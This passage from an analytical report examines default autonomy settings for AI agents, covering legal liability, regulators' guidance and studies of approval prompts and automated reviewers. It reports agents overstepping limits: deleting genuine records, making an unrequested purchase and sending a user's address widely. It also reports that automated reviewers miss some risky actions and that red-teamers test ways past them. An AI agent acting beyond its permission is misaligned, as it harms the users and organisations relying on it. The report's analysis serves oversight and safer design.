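The Tesla verdict is only a partial precedent for agents. A jury verdict doesn't bind other courts, and Florida law doesn't require claimants to prove a reasonable alternative design. McGee had also switched Autopilot on himself, so the dispute was about the limits Tesla had left out, not a default he had kept.

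Most harm that coding agents cause is financial, and American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. They also disagree about whether software is a product. A company that loses data may therefore have to rely on its contract with the agent's maker.

### Regulators' guidance on agents

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), from Britain's consumer regulator, the CMA, covers businesses that use agents to deal with customers. It makes a business as responsible for its agent as for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A shop whose agent wrongly refuses refunds can't defend itself by blaming the maker's default setting, and could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

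The CMA wants a person to check regularly that the agent makes correct decisions, but neither it nor the ICO has recommended a particular setting. In *Innovation opportunities*, the ICO expresses interest in agents with data protection by default built in at a fundamental level.

Singapore has published more detailed guidance, which is voluntary. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it in January, and the government updated it in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to require human approval for irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data. Under the framework, an agent should by default have only the access its task needs, for a limited time or session. If the person who approves actions can't be reached, the system should refuse the action.

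IMDA praises the mix of presets and user settings in CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent. Approval for file edits expires at the end of the session, while approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can prompt the user for approval again.

IMDA also recommends measuring how often people reject an agent's actions and how quickly they respond, because few rejections can be a sign of rubber-stamping. By that standard, the 3% refusal rate in Claude Code would be a reason to investigate.

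The framework puts much of the work on the organisation that deploys the agent. It describes the configurations of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, as "permissive by default" and tells organisations to tighten them. A large company can do this, but a family that installs the same agent has no security team to do it.

### A deleted patient database

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic in Lyon buys a newly released agent in January 2027 and leaves it on its default setting, automated review. The clinic asks it to remove duplicate entries from the patient database. The agent also deletes 3,000 genuine records, the reviewing model classifies the deletions as part of the clean-up, and there is no backup. Assume France has put the product liability directive into national law.

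The table compares the clinic and its patients with two other users who suffer the same mistake.

| Who loses out | Likely claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic | Against the maker, under their contract | The contract may limit the maker's liability |
| A patient | Against the clinic, under the GDPR | The patient must show that a breach of the GDPR caused damage |
| A person at home who loses family photos | Against the maker, as a defective product | The person must show a defect, and a backup would remove most of the loss |
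| A clinic in the United States | Against the maker, under their contract | Limits in the contract and on claims for financial loss |

The French clinic can't claim under the product liability directive, because it is a company and its records are professional data. French courts can strike out a contract term that makes the maker's main obligation meaningless, but they may uphold a cap on compensation. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to set secure defaults won't apply yet, and neither will Article 14, which might not cover this agent anyway.

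Under the GDPR, the clinic is the controller of its patients' data and has to keep it secure and available. Losing the records is a data breach even if nobody stole them, and the clinic must normally report it to the regulator within 72 hours. The clinic can't simply blame the default, because it chose the agent and gave it access to the database. Patients could also claim against a maker that handles the data on the clinic's behalf, but only if the maker broke its own duties or the clinic's instructions.

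The case of the person who lost family photos would test the preset itself most directly. The maker might first point to a warning that agents make mistakes and that users should supervise important changes. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe. The warning would help more if it were specific and appeared just before the deletion.

The maker could also argue that the user was free to switch to manual approval. Under the directive, a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, much as the Florida jury divided responsibility. A user who had read about the danger and ignored it might lose part of the claim, but it is hard to see why leaving a consumer product on its default settings would count as a fault.

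The maker's best argument is probably that automated review is safer on average, since it blocked many more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's experiment. This could be decisive in American law. Under the Restatement, an alternative design fails if it would have prevented the accident but created other dangers at least as great, and replacing automated review with prompts might create such dangers.

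The argument fails against a claimant who proposes adding a protection. Automated review with recoverable deletion would keep the better average results and save the photos. The maker would have to explain why it left out a precaution that places almost no burden on users.

Publishing error rates also has legal consequences. Under EU law, makers can normally defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A company can't plausibly use this defence for a deletion its reviewer missed if it has already reported that the reviewer misses 17% of overeager actions. However, the same figures could help the company show that it tested the design carefully.

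No court appears to have decided whether an agent's default autonomy setting can be a design defect. It is also unsettled whether a user who clicked "don't ask again" months earlier shares the blame for a later deletion, and whether people are entitled to expect an automated reviewer to outperform a careful user or only an average one.

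## Ways to set an agent's default

The law does not require a particular autonomy setting, so makers can choose among several designs. Some let the user decide, while others leave the decision with the maker and only help the maker decide better.

### Making users choose

The best evidence on active choice comes from a financial company that used it without planning to. Until November 1997, its new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the retirement plan. About 95% returned it, probably because it came with other legally required forms. The company then replaced the form with a phone number that employees could call to join. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) reports that 69% of employees hired under the old system were in the plan after three months, compared with 41% of those hired under the new one.

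The gap narrowed to 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half. The deadline doesn't seem to have made people choose badly, since on average they immediately picked contribution rates that the later group took up to 30 months to reach. But the comparison can't separate the effect of forcing a choice from the effect of replacing paper with a phone call.

Forcing a choice also takes up the time of people who would have been happy with the preset. Carroll and colleagues built a model to weigh this against the losses from procrastination. In the model, a person on an unsuitable preset loses L each day, and the cost of changing it, c, varies from day to day. If p is the chance that the person acts on a given day, their expected total loss is

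φ = E(c | acts) + L(1 − p)/p

The first term is the average cost of changing the setting on the days when the person acts, and the second is the loss while they wait. Active choice makes everyone act on the first day, at an average cost of E(c). Forcing a choice is therefore better than a preset when the average φ across all users exceeds E(c).

Suppose that choosing an autonomy mode takes 5 to 15 minutes, depending on how busy the user is, and that an unsuitable preset wastes one minute a day. A strong procrastinator (β = 0.5) would have only about a 14% chance of changing an unsuitable preset on any given day. On average, they would lose about six minutes before making the change and almost six making it, for a total of 11.8 minutes. Active choice, which requires every user to choose a mode on the first day, would reduce this to 10 minutes, but it would also take 10 minutes from each user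 whose preset was already right. In this example, active choice is worthwhile only if the preset is wrong for more than about 85% of users.

More generally, active choice works best in the model when people procrastinate a lot and want different things. Developers do differ widely in how much autonomy they give their agents. But Carroll and colleagues also assume in the model that people know what suits them, which they consider reasonable for how much to save but not for which funds to buy. For funds, they expect a well-chosen default to do better.

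Choosing an autonomy setting is like choosing funds, because the risk depends on error rates that the maker can measure and most users can't. *Are You Sure?* (2026) found that 97.0% of users trusted agents to perform tasks correctly, but only 8.6% noticed the risk in a basic test.

Active choice moves the decision to the user, who may be worse at making it than the agent's maker. Carroll and colleagues suggest a compromise for retirement plans, in which employees must choose how much to save but their savings go into a default fund. An agent's maker could likewise ask users about the things they know best, such as whether a folder has a backup or contains live passwords, and choose the mode based on their answers.

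### Drawing a boundary

A boundary default reduces interruptions without asking users to choose a mode. In an illustration by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 of 10,000 Codex actions went beyond the sandbox. At five seconds per prompt, a user would need almost 14 hours to approve all 10,000 actions but one hour to approve those 720. The actual saving over an ask-first default is smaller, because such a default normally lets the agent read files without asking. Trębacz and colleagues note that the proportions depend on the task, the environment and the sandbox's configuration.

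The remaining prompts can still be tedious. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 actions, so a person who agreed with it would have refused about one in a hundred. Trębacz and colleagues say the actions that need approval are often ordinary network requests or simple Python scripts.

OpenAI advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the boundary first. They can let the agent write to one more folder, or exempt a specific test command instead of everything that starts with `python`. If such changes removed 500 harmless requests from the illustration, the user would spend 18 minutes on prompts instead of an hour. The seven actions that the reviewer denied would then be among 220 requests, or about one in 31.

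If the sandbox is too strict, frustrated users may switch to full access and lose its protection. A slightly looser sandbox that people keep may therefore be safer. Sandbox boundaries are also harder to draw for an agent that manages an inbox, because it may use the same account to read a harmless newsletter and to send a damaging reply.

A boundary default mainly improves the maker's decision. The maker decides where the boundary is and what the agent can do inside it without review, while the user decides on exceptions.

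### Different presets for different actions

A maker can also preset separate rules for reading, sending, paying and deleting. In a survey of software practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of the 107 who answered questions about permissions were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions, and 69.2% were less willing to let an agent delete files. Most would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or root access (56.1%), which gives control of the whole computer.

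These answers support a preset that allows ordinary reading and blocks root access. Opinions on deletion were more divided, since only 23.4% would never allow it. One interviewee, whose agent had asked to delete the computer's C drive, preferred to make any justified deletions personally.

Letting users write such rules themselves worked badly in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. One group of 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They blocked about 40% of the actions that overreached, compared with about 60% among participants who were asked to approve each action.

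The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which mostly postponed the decision. They were then prompted about 199 of the 245 overreaching actions and approved 133. Their "never" rules blocked another 31 actions, and their "allow" rules let 15 through. If they had refused prompts as often as the group that was prompted for every action, they would have blocked about 61%, so the rules themselves don't explain the poor result. Participants may have been less careful because they thought their rules already protected them, but the study can't establish this. Assignment also wasn't fully random, because everyone recruited in the final period joined the group with rules.

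The experiment is weaker evidence against rules that the maker presets. A preset of "never" for private information would have blocked two of the seven overreaching actions without stopping anything the user had requested, but only because none of the requested tasks needed private information. A general rule on spending would have been less useful, because it would have either blocked or allowed both the payment for an airport ride that the user wanted and the agent's attempt to buy a $25 lounge pass that the user hadn't mentioned.

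The software also has to recognise what kind of action a tool performs. In a separate test in the same paper, a language model identified the main kind of action for 90% of 100 unfamiliar tools from their names and descriptions. But in a simulation where users had forbidden one kind of action, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this to 11%, but raised the share of harmless tools stopped or questioned from 4% to 7%. The test deliberately included difficult tools, so these aren't typical error rates. Coding agents pose a harder problem because the same shell tool can read, send or delete files.

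If the maker sets the rules, separate presets improve its decision because it can treat a calendar lookup differently from a bank transfer. If users set the rules, they take over the decision only when they choose something other than "ask".

### Predicting what each user wants

Even when each kind of action has its own preset, those presets are the same for every user. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether software could learn individual preferences. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with tools such as a banking or travel service. The possible answers for each piece of data were always, yes this time, no this time, or never. Five of the questions included data that the tools didn't need.

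Participants chose "always share" for 56% of entertainment requests but only 22% of finance requests. Even within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but 17.8% of those involving a cloud drive, which the assistant used to get documents such as passport scans.

Wu and colleagues then built a model to predict these answers. A language model received the person's earlier answers, age range, education and attitudes to privacy, along with predictions based on people who had answered similarly. It was correct for 85.1% of the requests. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for its most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of requests, so an agent that relied on them would still have to ask about the rest.

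The model's overall accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because about 69% of the answers in the data were "always share", and a program that shared everything would have been right that often. Without any of the user's earlier answers, the model was right 66.9% of the time, no better than that program. New users have no earlier answers but need a preset immediately. With answers to one to four earlier questions, accuracy rose to 77.7%.

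Wu and colleagues also tested the model only on "always" and "never" answers. The 85.1% figure therefore excludes more than half of participants' answers, in which people decided for one occasion only and wanted to be asked again next time. The model would also have shared 15.2% of the data that people had said never to share.

A correct prediction of what a user would share can still be unsafe, because the user may be mistaken. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed some data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and a model trained on their answers could learn to repeat the mistake. The study covered only data sharing in imagined situations, so it doesn't show whether software could predict which commands or payments a user would approve.

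A personalised preset leaves the decision with the maker, who builds the model and sets how confident it must be to act without asking. The user's earlier answers influence the result, but the user makes fewer decisions than under an ask-first default. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend giving users clear ways to make and revoke decisions themselves.

### Letting approvals expire

Users also create lasting permissions when they choose "always" or "don't ask again". Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may approve out of fatigue. Setting approvals to expire limits how long a careless one stays in effect.

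If Codex's automated reviewer denies an action, the user can approve that exact action for one retry in the same context. The approval doesn't cover similar actions later, and the reviewer can still refuse the retry. Claude Code's allow rules, by contrast, don't expire.

The sooner approvals expire, the more prompts users see. A programmer who uses the same 10 approved commands in each of five daily sessions would see 50 extra prompts a day if approvals ended with the session, but only 10 a month if they lasted a month. Seeing 50 extra prompts a day could easily lead the programmer to switch to no-review mode.

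Monthly renewals might also leave many bad rules in place. If users renewed rules as readily as they approve ordinary prompts in Claude Code, about 42% of bad rules would survive a year at the 93% approval rate Anthropic first reported, and about 69% would at the 97% rate it reported in August 2026. A maker could instead cancel any rule the agent hasn't used for a month. This would remove forgotten permissions without adding prompts for the commands a programmer uses every day.

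An expiry date also doesn't limit what an agent can do before then. It wouldn't have helped Matt Robb, whose permission let Muse send his address to everyone who made an offer. If the permission had covered only one recipient, Muse would have had to ask again before sending the address to anyone else. Salerno and colleagues similarly suggest letting users choose whether a refusal covers a single command or the agent's whole approach.

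Expiring approvals return the decision to the user from time to time, if the user reads the new prompt. No experiment described here has measured whether they reduce harm.

### Changing a default already in use

A maker can change a default without realising how much it matters. The company that Carroll and colleagues studied introduced its phone system for convenience and didn't expect that fewer new employees would join the retirement plan as a result. Redesigning an agent's setup screen could have a similarly unexpected effect, so the maker should compare users' settings before and after any redesign.

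Telling people about a new default is necessary, but few may act on the information. Carroll and colleagues analysed a survey sent to 1,503 employees of another company who weren't saving in its retirement plan. It asked how much they should be saving and when they planned to join. Over the next four months, 3.3% of the 123 who replied joined, compared with 3.7% of those who didn't. The 3.3% is only about four people, but the text messages at Roshan also had little effect.

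Making the alternative easy to choose worked better. Participation in retirement plans rose by 10 to 25 percentage points when employees could join by signing and returning a postcard with the choices already filled in, or through a simplified website. A notice about a new autonomy setting should therefore include a button that keeps the old one, not just instructions for finding the settings menu.

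When makers change a default, they should leave users' saved choices alone, but this protects only people who have saved one. Users who like the existing default have no reason to save it, as Anthropic's switch showed. A maker replacing an ask-first default could require users who have recently refused commands to choose a mode. This would let the people most likely to lose a useful check decide, without interrupting everyone else.

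Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people to choose more than once. An employer could require employees who aren't saving to make a choice every year, when they select their other benefits. An agent's maker could ask users again after a month, when they know more about the product. In the search engine experiment, far more people chose Bing after trying it. But a month without an accident is little evidence of how likely rare disasters are, so the maker should also show users a record of the agent's risky actions when it asks.

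A staged rollout lets the maker stop if something goes wrong. Assigning users to the stages at random gives much better evidence, because customers on different plans may face different risks. The groups also need to be large. Suppose one user in 1,000 suffers serious harm each month under the old default, and the new one halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the maker would need about 47,000 users in each group. Outside researchers rarely have access to that many, so they depend on what the maker publishes.

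The maker should report how many people still use the new setting after a week and after three months, how many switched back, and how much serious harm occurred in each group across all sessions. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI monitors how often its automated reviewer receives, approves and rejects requests, how much delay it adds, and how often users override it. These figures show how much the reviewer interferes with users' work, but not how much harm it misses. OpenAI looks for such failures by having people and AI systems try to get past the reviewer. These tests can find weaknesses but can't show how often they harm users.

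Requiring users to choose gives them more control over the change. Random rollouts and published results mainly improve the maker's decision, but also let customers and regulators check whether it was good.
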